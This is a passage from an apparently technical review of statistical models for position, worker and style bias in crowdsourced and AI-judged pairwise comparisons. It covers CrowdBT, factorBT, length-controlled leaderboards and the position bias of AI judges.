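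But this calculation relies heavily on the assumption that gaps between scores add up exactly. Suppose that workers have no preference for either side but click at random in one task out of five, and that the true gaps are 2 between A and B and 2 between B and C. Random clicks shrink large gaps more than small ones, so the log-odds are about 1.42 for A over B, 1.42 for B over C and 2.05 for A over C. The model then estimates a position bias of nearly 0.8 when the true bias is zero, and gaps between neighbours of about 0.6 when the true gaps are 2. Showing pairs in both arrangements prevents this mistake, because b can then be estimated directly from the difference between the two arrangements.

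Even with a good arrangement, too few answers can make b impossible to estimate. If the left item wins every time, the likelihood keeps rising as b grows. Butler and Whelan describe a way to find such problems before fitting the model, by checking the results for loops. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each time from the left, the estimate of b can't fall without limit. A similar loop of wins from the right stops it from rising without limit.

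### When the advantage differs between pairs

The position term assumes that being on the left adds the same amount to the log-odds of every pair. This suits workers who lean left mainly when they are unsure, but not workers who click without looking. The following table shows what an analyst would estimate from one pair with balanced sides and many answers, if one answer in five is a blind click on the left:

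| True difference | Estimate without a position term | Estimate with a position term | Estimated b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.56 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 2.76 | 1.46 |

The position term, b, recovers only part of the gap between items that is lost when workers click without looking. The estimate of b also grows with the difference between the items, even though the share of these blind clicks stays the same. An analyst can therefore check for blind clicks by estimating b separately for close and easy pairs. If b is much larger for the easy pairs, some workers are probably not looking at the items.

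Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, questions the constant advantage for a different reason. In chess, White moves first, and Glickman suggests that strong players make better use of this than weak ones. Glickman's model lets b rise or fall with the average score of the two opponents. In 11,802 decisive games between chess masters, White's advantage seemed to grow slightly with the players' ratings, but the evidence was inconclusive. In crowdsourcing, such a model could test whether looking first at one side matters more between two good items than between two bad ones, as the attentional model of Tavares and colleagues predicts it should.

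A position effect can also differ from item to item. A long text, for example, may gain more from being read first than a short one. Butler and Whelan point out that an analyst can allow for this by treating each item as two competitors, one when it is on the left and one when it is on the right. This doubles the number of scores to estimate, so it needs far more data. They add that the same position advantage for every item may seem to fit only because there are too few results to reveal the differences.

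Models can include "cannot decide" answers as well. In one version that Glickman describes, each possible answer has a weight:

- left: e^(s_i + b/2)
- right: e^(s_j − b/2)
- cannot decide: ν × e^((s_i + s_j)/2)

The chance of each answer is its weight divided by the sum of all three weights. The number ν (nu) sets how often workers are undecided. If two items are equally good, b is 0.4 and ν is 0.5, workers choose the left item 48% of the time and the right one 32%, and can't decide in the other 20%. The odds of left against right are the same as if there were no third button, so the analyst doesn't have to split the undecided answers between the items. Such models are still in use; for example, *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) combines ties with a position term and traces the term back to Davidson and Beaver.

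If the form also asks undecided workers which item they would choose if they had to, the analyst can estimate b separately for these forced choices. If b is large for them and near zero for the other answers, that would suggest that the bias comes from workers favoring one position when they guess.

### A reliability for each worker

A single b describes the average worker. If half of the workers favor the item on the left and half favor the one on the right, b comes out near zero and the model corrects almost nothing. The model also gives a careful worker and a careless one the same influence on the scores.

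CrowdBT, a model by Chen and colleagues, deals with differences in care. It gives each worker k a reliability η_k (the Greek letter eta) between 0 and 1:

P(worker k prefers i to j) = η_k f(s_i − s_j) + (1 − η_k) f(s_j − s_i).

With a reliability of 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With a reliability of 0.5, the chance is one half whatever the scores are, so the worker's answers have no effect on the ranking. A worker with a reliability of 0 consistently gives the opposite of the right answer, perhaps after misreading the question, and the model reverses these answers and uses them.

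CrowdBT has no position term, but it can still correct for some position bias. If the sides are random, a worker who always clicks left will agree with the true order about half the time, so the estimated reliability should be near 0.5. A worker who clicks left blindly in one task out of five and otherwise judges normally would have a reliability of 0.9. If the estimates are accurate, the model restores the full gaps between the scores, which a position term alone does not.

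Chen and colleagues tested CrowdBT on 4,000 simulated answers about 100 items. They measured accuracy as the share of pairs that the ranking put in the right order, so a random ranking would score about 0.5. When workers' average reliability was 0.67, accuracy was 0.800 with the ordinary model and 0.869 with CrowdBT. But when the average was 0.33, CrowdBT's accuracy was 0.109, so it ranked most pairs backwards.

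This happened because the formula gives the same result if we reverse all the scores and replace each reliability r with 1 − r, so the workers' answers alone can't determine which version is right. The fitting started with all workers treated as reliable, which led to the version in which the unreliable majority was right. When it started instead from each worker's results on five questions with known answers, accuracy rose to 0.897. A model of worker quality therefore doesn't replace control questions, at least when many workers may have misunderstood the task.

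The gain was smaller with real workers. On CrowdFlower, 624 people chose which of two texts was harder to read. At its best setting, CrowdBT put 69.8% of the text pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. CrowdBT rated about half of the workers as perfect, so there was less to correct than in most of the simulations.

Researchers still use this approach. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses CrowdBT as one of its methods for combining crowdsourced comparisons, and *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) presents a newer model of rater quality that is faster to fit.

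### factorBT: judging or reacting

The factorBT model of Bugakova and colleagues estimates both how often a worker judges the items and what the worker reacts to otherwise. The chance that worker k prefers i to j is

f(g_k) f(s_i − s_j) + (1 − f(g_k)) f(x · r_k).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- s_i and s_j are the scores of the two items, and f is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model.
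- g_k is a number for worker k, and f(g_k) is the chance that this worker judges the items. If g_k is 0, the worker judges half the time. If it is 1.39, the worker judges 80% of the time.
- x is a list of the irrelevant features of this comparison. In the tests, an entry is 1 if item i has the feature and item j doesn't, −1 if only j has it, and 0 if both or neither have it. For position, the entry is 1 if i is on the left and −1 if it is on the right.
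- r_k is a list of worker k's reactions to these features, with one number per feature. A positive number means that the feature attracts the worker.
- x · r_k multiplies each feature by the worker's reaction to it and adds up the results.

Suppose i's score is 0.4 lower than j's, i is on the left, and j has a familiar design. The entries of x are then 1 for position and −1 for design. Suppose also that a worker judges 80% of the time and reacts the other 20%, with a reaction of 2 to the left side and 0.5 to the design, so x · r_k is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. This worker chooses i 40% of the time when judging and 82% of the time when reacting. The irrelevant features therefore raise the worse item's overall chance of being chosen from 40% to 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 82%, or about 48%.

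The model describes a worker who always clicks left by a very low g_k and a large reaction to the left side. For workers like these, it is a better description than a position term. It assumes that a worker's bias is as strong for easy pairs as for close ones, which we can see by comparing how often an item wins on the left with how often it wins on the right:

| True difference | Left-right gap with 20% blind clicks on the left | Left-right gap with a position term of 0.405 |
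|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 points | 20 points |
| 1 | 20 points | 16 points |
| 2 | 20 points | 9 points |
| 4 | 20 points | 1 point |

If workers favor the left item only when they are unsure, the last column is closer to the truth, and factorBT is the wrong model for them. It keeps their good answers, but it assumes they are equally likely to ignore the items in every pair, however confusing the pair is.

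### Tests of factorBT

Bugakova and colleagues first tested whether the model could recover known values from simulated data. The simulation had 100 workers, 100 items, 4,000 answers and two irrelevant features. The correlation between the true and estimated values was 0.92 for the items' scores, 0.81 for the workers' g_k, and about 0.5 for the workers' reactions to each feature. So the model estimated who was biased much more accurately than what they reacted to. This is partly unavoidable, because workers who nearly always judge the items themselves provide little information about how they react to irrelevant features.

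The paper also reports a ranking accuracy of 0.51 for this simulation, using the same measure as Chen and colleagues. A random order would score about the same, yet Bugakova and colleagues describe the ranking as close to the true one. The correlation of 0.92 between the scores would normally go with an accuracy of nearly 0.9, so one of the two numbers is probably a mistake, and the simulation is weak evidence either way.

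The test was also easy. The true scores were whole numbers from 0 to 99. If the researchers put them directly into the formula, as the description suggests, more than nine pairs in ten had a gap of at least 5, and a worker not influenced by an irrelevant feature would judge such a pair correctly over 99% of the time. Almost every wrong answer would then come from an irrelevant feature, which is rarely true of real workers.

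The next test used a version of the reading-difficulty comparisons that Chen and colleagues had collected, with 13,856 answers from 624 workers about 1,424 pairs of texts. Bugakova and colleagues added simulated workers who each gave 22 answers and always chose the first text, passage A. They increased the number of simulated workers in steps until it matched the number of real workers. factorBT was the most accurate method before they added any simulated workers. Its accuracy hardly changed as they added more, while the accuracy of the other methods, including CrowdBT, fell.

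CrowdBT should give one-sided workers a reliability of about 0.5, but it probably failed here because each pair kept the same order for every worker. The simulated workers then all agreed with each other, and CrowdBT tends to rate workers who agree as reliable. If the sides had been redrawn for each answer, the same workers would often have contradicted each other, and CrowdBT might have done much better. The test therefore shows that a position term helps when the sides are fixed for each pair, but it may exaggerate the benefit for a well-designed task.

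The simulated workers also suited factorBT unusually well, because they behaved exactly as the model assumes a fully biased worker does. The starting values for the fit also gave less weight to anyone who had always chosen the same answer. Real workers with a position bias, however, often click both sides, as most of the people flagged in the face comparison did.

### Google against Yandex

The other two tests used pages of search results. The first was the comparison of Google's first page with Yandex's fifth, which Google should have won. It had 194 workers and 133 queries, with 20 answers per query. In the second, workers compared Yandex's first page for a query with Google's first page for a spoiled version of it, such as "Tom" instead of "Tom and Jerry", so Yandex should have won. This test had 125 queries and 2,500 answers. For each method, the researchers calculated the average chance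 that the better page would win, and counted the result as correct if this was above one half.

When they added workers who always clicked left to the first set, only factorBT's result stayed stable. But the ordinary Bradley-Terry model also correctly ranked Google first, however many of these workers they added, so the correction improved only the estimate of Google's lead.

In the second set, half of the added workers always clicked left and the other half always chose Yandex. Only factorBT and CrowdBT identified the correct winner throughout, and CrowdBT was the more stable of the two, although it doesn't model bias. When the added workers were all of one kind, factorBT was stable. Bugakova and colleagues don't explain the difference.

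One possible reason is that factorBT has to estimate too many numbers from too few answers. With two features it estimates three numbers per worker, or 582 for the 194 real workers, who gave about 13 answers each. A worker who always clicks left may also have chosen Yandex in nine of 13 tasks by chance, and with so few answers it is hard to tell whether the worker was favoring the left side or Yandex. CrowdBT doesn't need to make this distinction, because it estimates only one number per worker, which reflects how useful the worker's answers are.

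The description of this test is also puzzling, because Yandex was supposed to win and the added workers who always chose it pushed the result in the right direction. With as many added workers as real ones, Yandex should have won a simple count of votes unless fewer than a quarter of the original answers favoured it. Yet the ordinary model failed. Either the spoiled queries badly misled the real workers, or the description contains a mistake. The finding that CrowdBT works better with two biases at once is therefore less certain than it looks.

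### Reliability or bias?

factorBT improves on the ordinary model in two ways at once. It gives less weight to unreliable workers, and it estimates which features they react to. Bugakova and colleagues did not test these two parts separately. They could have done so by setting all of the reactions r_k to zero. The second half of the formula would then always be one half, so that workers would guess evenly whenever they did not judge the items. If this simpler model had done as well as the full one, the bias part would have been unnecessary.

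A later comparison by researchers connected with Toloka used real answers without any simulated workers. Ustalov, Pavlichenko and Tseitlin (2021), in *Learning from Crowds with Crowd-Kit*, tested a model called noisyBT, which is based on factorBT. According to Toloka's documentation of *NoisyBradleyTerry*, it estimates a skill and a bias towards the left for each worker. They measured how well each ranking matched the true order, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and a random order scores about 0:

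| Task | Ordinary Bradley-Terry model | noisyBT |
|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | 0.246 | 0.238 |
| Age of faces | 0.737 | 0.744 |

The differences are tiny and point in opposite directions. This is expected for the faces, because workers had clicked left and right about equally often. The result for the reading task is harder to explain, because factorBT had beaten the ordinary model there in the original paper. The two comparisons used different software and measures, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. But together they suggest that correcting for position helps little when one-sided workers are rare.

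### Personal taste and side bias

Both CrowdBT and factorBT assume that there is one true order and that workers who depart from it are unreliable or biased. When people compare universities, some of them simply want different things. Xu and colleagues, who also developed the method of flagging biased workers with decoys, therefore built a model with room for both taste and bias. It codes answers as 1 for left and −1 for right, as their simpler model did, and treats each answer as

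(s_i + t_ki) − (s_j + t_kj) + b_k + noise.

Here s_i is the score that most people share, t_ki is how much more worker k likes item i than most people do, and b_k is worker k's side bias. The model extends HodgeRank, which finds scores by least squares instead of maximum likelihood. It is called "mixed-effects HodgeRank" because it combines effects that everyone shares with effects specific to individuals.

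Taste and side bias are separable because taste does not depend on the side where an item appears. Someone who likes small universities will choose them on the left and on the right. Separating the two requires the sides to vary for that particular worker, and it takes many answers because the model estimates a taste for every item as well as a bias for every worker. As in the method with decoys, tastes and biases start at zero and become nonzero one by one, but here the procedure stops when adding more would no longer improve predictions of answers that the researchers had set aside.

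The researchers fitted the model to 70% of the answers and predicted the rest. The errors were as follows:

| Task | Common scores only | With taste and side bias |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.130 | 0.095 |
| Age of faces | 0.572 | 0.446 |
| Quality of versions of one photograph | 0.514 | 0.324 |
| Universities | 0.822 | 0.720 |

These are apparently average squared errors, so a model that predicted 0 for every real answer would score 1. In the simulation, random noise alone produces an error of 0.09, so the model captured nearly all the predictable variation. Among the tasks with real people, the gain was largest for the photographs, the task with the default left button.

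A model can predict people's choices better without ranking the items better. If somebody always clicks left, a model that accounts for side bias can predict that person's next click perfectly, even if the items' scores have hardly changed. The researchers didn't report whether adding taste and side bias to the model brought the common ranking of faces closer to the true ages.

The results for the photographs also show how bias can be mistaken for taste. Of the ten people whose tastes the model first marked as unusual, nine had clicked the same side every time. Their clicks revealed no preference, so the model estimated that they liked all of the photographs about equally, which is far from what most people thought. An analyst should therefore check a worker's side bias before concluding that the worker has unusual preferences.

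Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) later extended this approach in *From Social to Individuals* by combining it with the Bradley-Terry model. They argue that a single reliability per worker is too crude, because people who click one side are not trying to give wrong answers. CrowdBT doesn't necessarily treat them as if they were, since it can give them a reliability of 0.5 and ignore them. But you can't tell from this value whether a worker guesses, clicks left or has unusual tastes, which someone trying to improve the task needs to know.

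### Workers who favour a group of items

A worker can also favour a whole group of items, such as photographs of men or pages from a certain company. We can model this with the earlier formula for item features by giving each worker k a separate bonus c_k for items in the group. With x_i equal to 1 for these items and 0 for all others,

P(worker k prefers i to j) = f((s_i + c_k x_i) − (s_j + c_k x_j)).

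If both items belong to the group, the bonuses cancel out, so the bias affects only pairs with one item in the group. This model assumes that a biased worker always judges the items but sees those in the group as better than they are, whereas factorBT assumes that the worker sometimes ignores the items. The two models can give quite different results when every worker is slightly biased but none is careless, because factorBT relies on identifying careless workers.

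The group model can estimate how workers differ in the bonus they give to a group's items. Suppose item A belongs to the group and item B doesn't. Half of the workers choose A 62% of the time, a log-odds of 0.49, and the other half choose it 50% of the time, a log-odds of 0. The first half's bonus for A must then be 0.49 larger than the second half's. With enough answers from each worker, the model can find this difference even if nobody knows which item is better.

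The model can't estimate the average bias. The same answers could mean that A and B are equally good, the first half overrates A by 0.49 and the second half is fair, or that A is better by 0.49, the first half is fair and the second half underrates A by that amount. However many workers and answers there are, adding any amount to every worker's bias and subtracting it from the scores of all items in the group leaves every prediction unchanged.

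The analyst has to make an assumption to settle the matter. Assuming that the biases average zero puts A ahead of B by about 0.25 in this example. That is reasonable when some workers favour the group and others disfavour it to the same extent. It fails when most people share the bias, as they seem to in the comparison of faces, where workers tended to see women as younger than men of the same age. The model could then identify workers who were more biased than their colleagues, but the shared error would stay in the ranking.

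We can also assume that the items in the group are, on average, as good as the others. This removes any bias the group shares, but if the groups really differ in average quality, it removes that difference too.

### What an item feature needs

The search-page tests have the same limitation. Each query had its own two pages, one from each company, so the Yandex design always appeared on the Yandex page. If all workers had reacted to that design in the same way, factorBT could have fit their answers just as well by scoring the Yandex pages higher. It could detect only workers who chose Yandex noticeably more often than others. Bugakova and colleagues knew which page should win from how they had chosen the pages, not from the model.

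Knowing the right winner isn't enough to measure the bias either. Suppose Yandex's fifth page gets 52.5% of the choices against Google's first page, a log-odds of 0.1 in its favour. Since Yandex's results are worse, its design must add more than 0.1, but it could add 0.2 or 2, depending on how much worse the results are.

The best data come from showing the same content with and without the feature. The small Bing experiment with the green background did this. The green page got 32% of the choices on the left and 21% on the right, which are log-odds of −0.75 and −1.32. Using the same calculation as for A and B at the start, we find that the background (an item feature) lowers a page's log-odds by about 1.04, and that being on the left (a position feature) raises them by about 0.29.

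A researcher could do the same for a familiar design by showing one company's results in both companies' styles. If the design has a small effect, about 400 answers would be enough to measure it to within 0.2. The researcher could then subtract the effect from the scores in the main ranking. This assumes that the design matters as much in ordinary comparisons as it does when the results are identical and workers have only the design to judge by. A safer test would also include pages with different results, each in both styles, to check whether the effect stays the same.

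The feature must also vary independently of the side and of other features. If the familiar design is always on the left, the model can estimate only the sum of the design's effect and b. If every page in that design also uses larger print, the model can't separate the design's effect on workers from the effect of the print size. This matters mainly to someone who plans to remove only one of those two effects.

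Some features can't be changed without changing the item. Shortening a long legal argument, for example, may also change how good it is. Analysts can instead compare the scores of many items that differ in the feature, and some leaderboards of AI models correct for the length and formatting of answers in a similar way. BradleyTerry2 can fit models in which measured features help to explain the scores. But if the feature is length, such a model shows only that longer items tend to win more often. To treat the whole effect as bias, the analyst has to know from experts, measured outcomes or experiments with altered items that longer items are no better on average than shorter ones of the same kind.

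## How large is the bias when people compare answers from AI systems?

The net bias toward one side seems to be small. Neither *Tracing How Annotators Think* nor Islam and Song found a clear preference for either position. If we treat the 3,000 answers in the first study as independent, it had about a 90% chance of finding a significant result if the true split was 53% to 47%. Islam and Song's result is less precise, because with 456 ratings the true share could be almost five percentage points away from 50%. People's choices were more lopsided in some other studies, but the causes are unclear. People's preference for longer answers is better documented, and randomising the sides doesn't remove it.

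If answers are randomly assigned to sides and each side wins about equally often, there can't be a large overall bias toward one side. But as with the comparisons of faces, some votes may still be biased toward one side and others toward the other, so that the biases cancel out. These biases matter little for a leaderboard, which averages each AI model's results over thousands of votes. They matter more when developers train a model on the votes, because a pair of answers may have only one vote, with no others to offset its bias.

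### Human totals that are hard to interpret

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) combined human votes from three public collections, including Chatbot Arena. In the resulting 27,734 pairs, people had preferred the second answer, B, almost exactly half the time, but the researchers had randomly relabelled the answers as A and B after people voted. The winning answer would have become B in about half of the pairs even if every voter had clicked on the left, so the even split is not evidence about position bias.

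*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) shows a much larger lean, towards answer A. Fifteen annotators at Toloka compared 2,205 pairs of AI answers in seven languages, earning $25 an hour on average and spending about 12 minutes on each pair. They judged which answer was more relevant, natural, truthful and safe, and which was better overall. They could call a tie, and they had to explain each choice in writing. Excluding ties, they preferred answer A in 58% to 64% of judgements on every criterion except safety, where the results varied by language.

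Chance can't explain this, since the overall-quality question alone produced about 1,900 judgements that were not ties. If position were the only cause, being A would add between 0.32 and 0.58 to an answer's log-odds of winning, about as much as being first did in Hunt's chewing-gum test. But the answers labelled A may have been better. Each question had answers from five AI models, which form ten pairs. If a program built the pairs by going down a fixed list of models, the first model on the list would be A in all four of its pairs. If that model won 80% of them and the other six pairs split evenly, A would win 62% of the time without position bias.

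Guessing that favored one side is an unlikely cause here, because undecided annotators could call a tie and everyone had to write reasons for each pair. An analyst could test for a position effect by adding a position term to a ranking model of these votes, if the AI models appeared often enough on both sides.

The human figures in Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026), in *PERSO*, are an even clearer warning against assuming that people who choose one position more often are biased towards it. Three computer science students read pairs of replies from a Reddit forum and chose the one that had changed the original poster's mind. Each student judged 20 pairs, and in most of them the persuasive reply came second. Suppose it came second in 14 of the 20. A student who was right 75% of the time, like the best of the three, would then choose the second reply about 12 times out of 20 without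 favouring either position. Zamani and colleagues advise caution for this reason. The replies also came from Reddit users, so the result wouldn't directly measure bias between AI answers even if the persuasive reply had come first as often as second.

### Votes in a code editor

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code editor extension in which volunteers vote in a more unusual layout. The extension suggests two ways to continue a program, one above the other, each from a different AI model. The programmer accepts the top suggestion with Tab or the bottom one with Shift+Tab, or ignores both and keeps typing. In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten AI models.

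The top suggestion is easier to accept regardless of its quality, because accepting it takes one key instead of two. Programmers may also favour it out of habit if they are used to accepting a single suggestion with Tab. Chi and colleagues randomise which model goes on top, so both advantages should help every model about equally often.

The extension also removes two other influences. It waits until both suggestions are ready, so programmers don't see the faster model's code first. It also starts the top suggestion by repeating the line the programmer has already begun. Otherwise the top suggestion would start in the middle of a line and the bottom one at the beginning, which was more likely to confuse people in pilot tests.

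The extension records which model was on top. For the ranking, the researchers code the top model as 1 and the bottom model as −1, record whether the top one won, and fit a Bradley-Terry model without a position term. An analyst could add that term as a single constant. With so many votes, an analyst could also use the share that went to the top suggestion to estimate the overall bias toward that position to within about one percentage point. But each user cast only seven votes on average, far too few to tell which individuals favour the top.

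### Longer answers

In the comparisons by Mikhailov and colleagues, people chose the longer answer 60.2% of the time. This is 0.41 in log-odds, as large as a fairly strong position bias.

Longer replies also did better on the Reddit forum that Zamani and colleagues studied. In 65.5% of their 200 pairs, the longer reply was the one that changed the poster's mind. Persuasive replies averaged 242 words and unpersuasive ones 155. This result measures which replies persuaded posters, who weren't comparing two replies side by side. It may also depend on how the researchers chose the pairs, since they required the persuasive reply to have more upvotes from other readers.

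The preference for longer answers varies by setting. Wedgwood and colleagues also found that users of a Reddit forum for academic advice generally favoured shorter and less formal comments. A correction for length that suits one kind of question may therefore be wrong for another.

### How a ranking can adjust for style

An analyst can add the difference in length to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(i's answer beats j's answer) = f(s_i − s_j + c × d).

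Here d is the length of i's answer minus the length of j's, and c is the effect of each unit of length on the log-odds. Chatbot Arena offers a version of its ranking with "style control", which uses this method and adds similar terms for headings, lists and bold text.

The method depends on an AI model writing a new answer to every question. The model's answer is sometimes much longer than its opponent's and sometimes about the same length, so the analyst can compare how often the model wins in each case. A photograph's features are the same in every comparison, so the votes can't separate their effect from the photograph's quality.

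Suppose voters compare models A and B many times. In half of the comparisons the answers are equally long, and each model wins 50%. In the other half A's answer is 200 words longer, and A wins 62%. Overall A wins 56%, so the ordinary statistical model gives it a lead of 0.24 in log-odds. With the length term, the statistical model estimates that every extra hundred words adds 0.24 to the log-odds, and A's lead falls to zero. If a third model, C, writes answers as short as B's and leads B by 0.1, C moves from below A to above it. When voters prefer longer answers, the length term generally lowers the rankings of models that write long answers and raises those of concise ones.

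Wedgwood and colleagues use a similar term to find out what voters like. For a feature such as answering a sensitive request instead of refusing, they calculate how much the chance of winning changes when the feature moves from one answer to the other, with the difference in length held fixed.

Using a single c for all questions is a strong assumption. It implies that a hundred extra words help a poem as much as a factual answer, and that the third hundred helps as much as the first. An analyst can estimate c separately for different kinds of question, but this takes more votes.

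### Is length a bias or part of quality?

One argument for correcting for length is that developers can easily train a model to write more. If longer answers win votes, the model will climb the leaderboard without becoming more useful. In the experiment by Xu, Zeng and colleagues, adding phrases that carried no information was enough to make some AI judges prefer an answer. Longer answers also take more time to read, which someone voting on a single pair may not consider.

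The opposing argument is that good answers are often longer because they contain more. An answer that warns about a dangerous combination of medicines needs more words than one that leaves the warning out. If voters reward the warning, the style adjustment credits part of its value to the extra words instead of to the model. The results from the Reddit forum partly support this argument, because the longer replies had changed someone's mind more often. But a persuasive reply can still be wrong, and people may be too easily impressed by a long argument.

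The votes alone can't settle the dispute, because the estimate of c combines the effects of padding and useful content. Separating the two requires rewritten answers, like the legal documents in Yang and colleagues' study.

Leaving out pairs with very unequal lengths doesn't separate the effect of length from that of quality either. Zamani and colleagues also asked AI models which reply was persuasive, then removed 33 pairs in which the persuasive reply was about five or more times as long as the other. Every model's accuracy fell, and that of the most accurate, Qwen-3.5-397B, dropped from 76% to 71.3%. These figures imply that it had been right about all 33 removed pairs. It may have recognised the better arguments or simply chosen the longer replies.

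The ordinary ranking estimates which model's answers people choose as written, while the length-adjusted ranking estimates which they would choose if the answers were equally long, assuming the rest of each answer stayed as good. Someone choosing a model needs the ordinary ranking if they share the voters' taste for length, but may find the adjusted one more useful if they plan to ask for short answers.

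### AI models as judges

AI judges are cheaper than crowdworkers, but many have a clear position bias, and its size and direction vary by judge. Wedgwood and colleagues had three AI models judge their relabelled pairs. The models saw the answers in the new random order, so here the totals do indicate position bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second answer 61.2% of the time, GPT-5.1 53.1% and Gemini 3 Flash 52.1%.

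Mikhailov and colleagues tested 12 AI judges with every pair in both orders. They scored a preference for the first answer as 1, a preference for the second as −1 and a tie as 0. The averages ranged from 0.48 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that strongly favoured the first answer, to −0.07 for GPT-5, which slightly favoured the second. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged zero, although its successor clearly favoured the second answer in the other study. The two studies used different questions and only one allowed ties, so the successor isn't necessarily more biased. Still, a developer can't assume a judge is unbiased because an earlier version was.

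The size of the bias can vary even for the same judge. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed tests in which older AI models chose the first text anywhere from 11% to 92% of the time. GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same comparison on the same day.

In *FiRE* (2026), more than 30% of AI judges' verdicts on English-to-Chinese translations changed when the researchers swapped the order. As with people, the bias seems to affect close comparisons most. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that GPT-4's position bias was strongest when the models were similar in quality and could almost disappear when one was much better.

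When AI judges replace crowdworkers, the usual methods can still correct a ranking for position bias. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) collected more than 410,000 judgements from 21 AI judges, with every pair shown in both orders. On data in which nearly every pair had the same order, a ranking method that ignored order became much less accurate, while a method with a separate position term for each judge stayed stable. Removing position bias did not make the AI judges agree with people, so the researchers also used a limited number of human votes to adjust the ranking.

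Adding more AI judges may not help much, because they often make the same errors. In the study by Mikhailov and colleagues, the five best judges agreed with each other more than with the human annotators, and their majority vote did slightly worse than the best single judge. Some of the disagreement with people may come from the human labels, since only one annotator labelled each pair before a reviewer checked it.

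Shared preferences can reverse a ranking. In the tests that Żatuchin reanalysed, five AI models chose between product descriptions written by people and by AI models. Each of the five chose GPT-4's descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time. The AI judges saw every pair in both orders, so position bias can't explain why their ranking was the reverse of the human judges' ranking.
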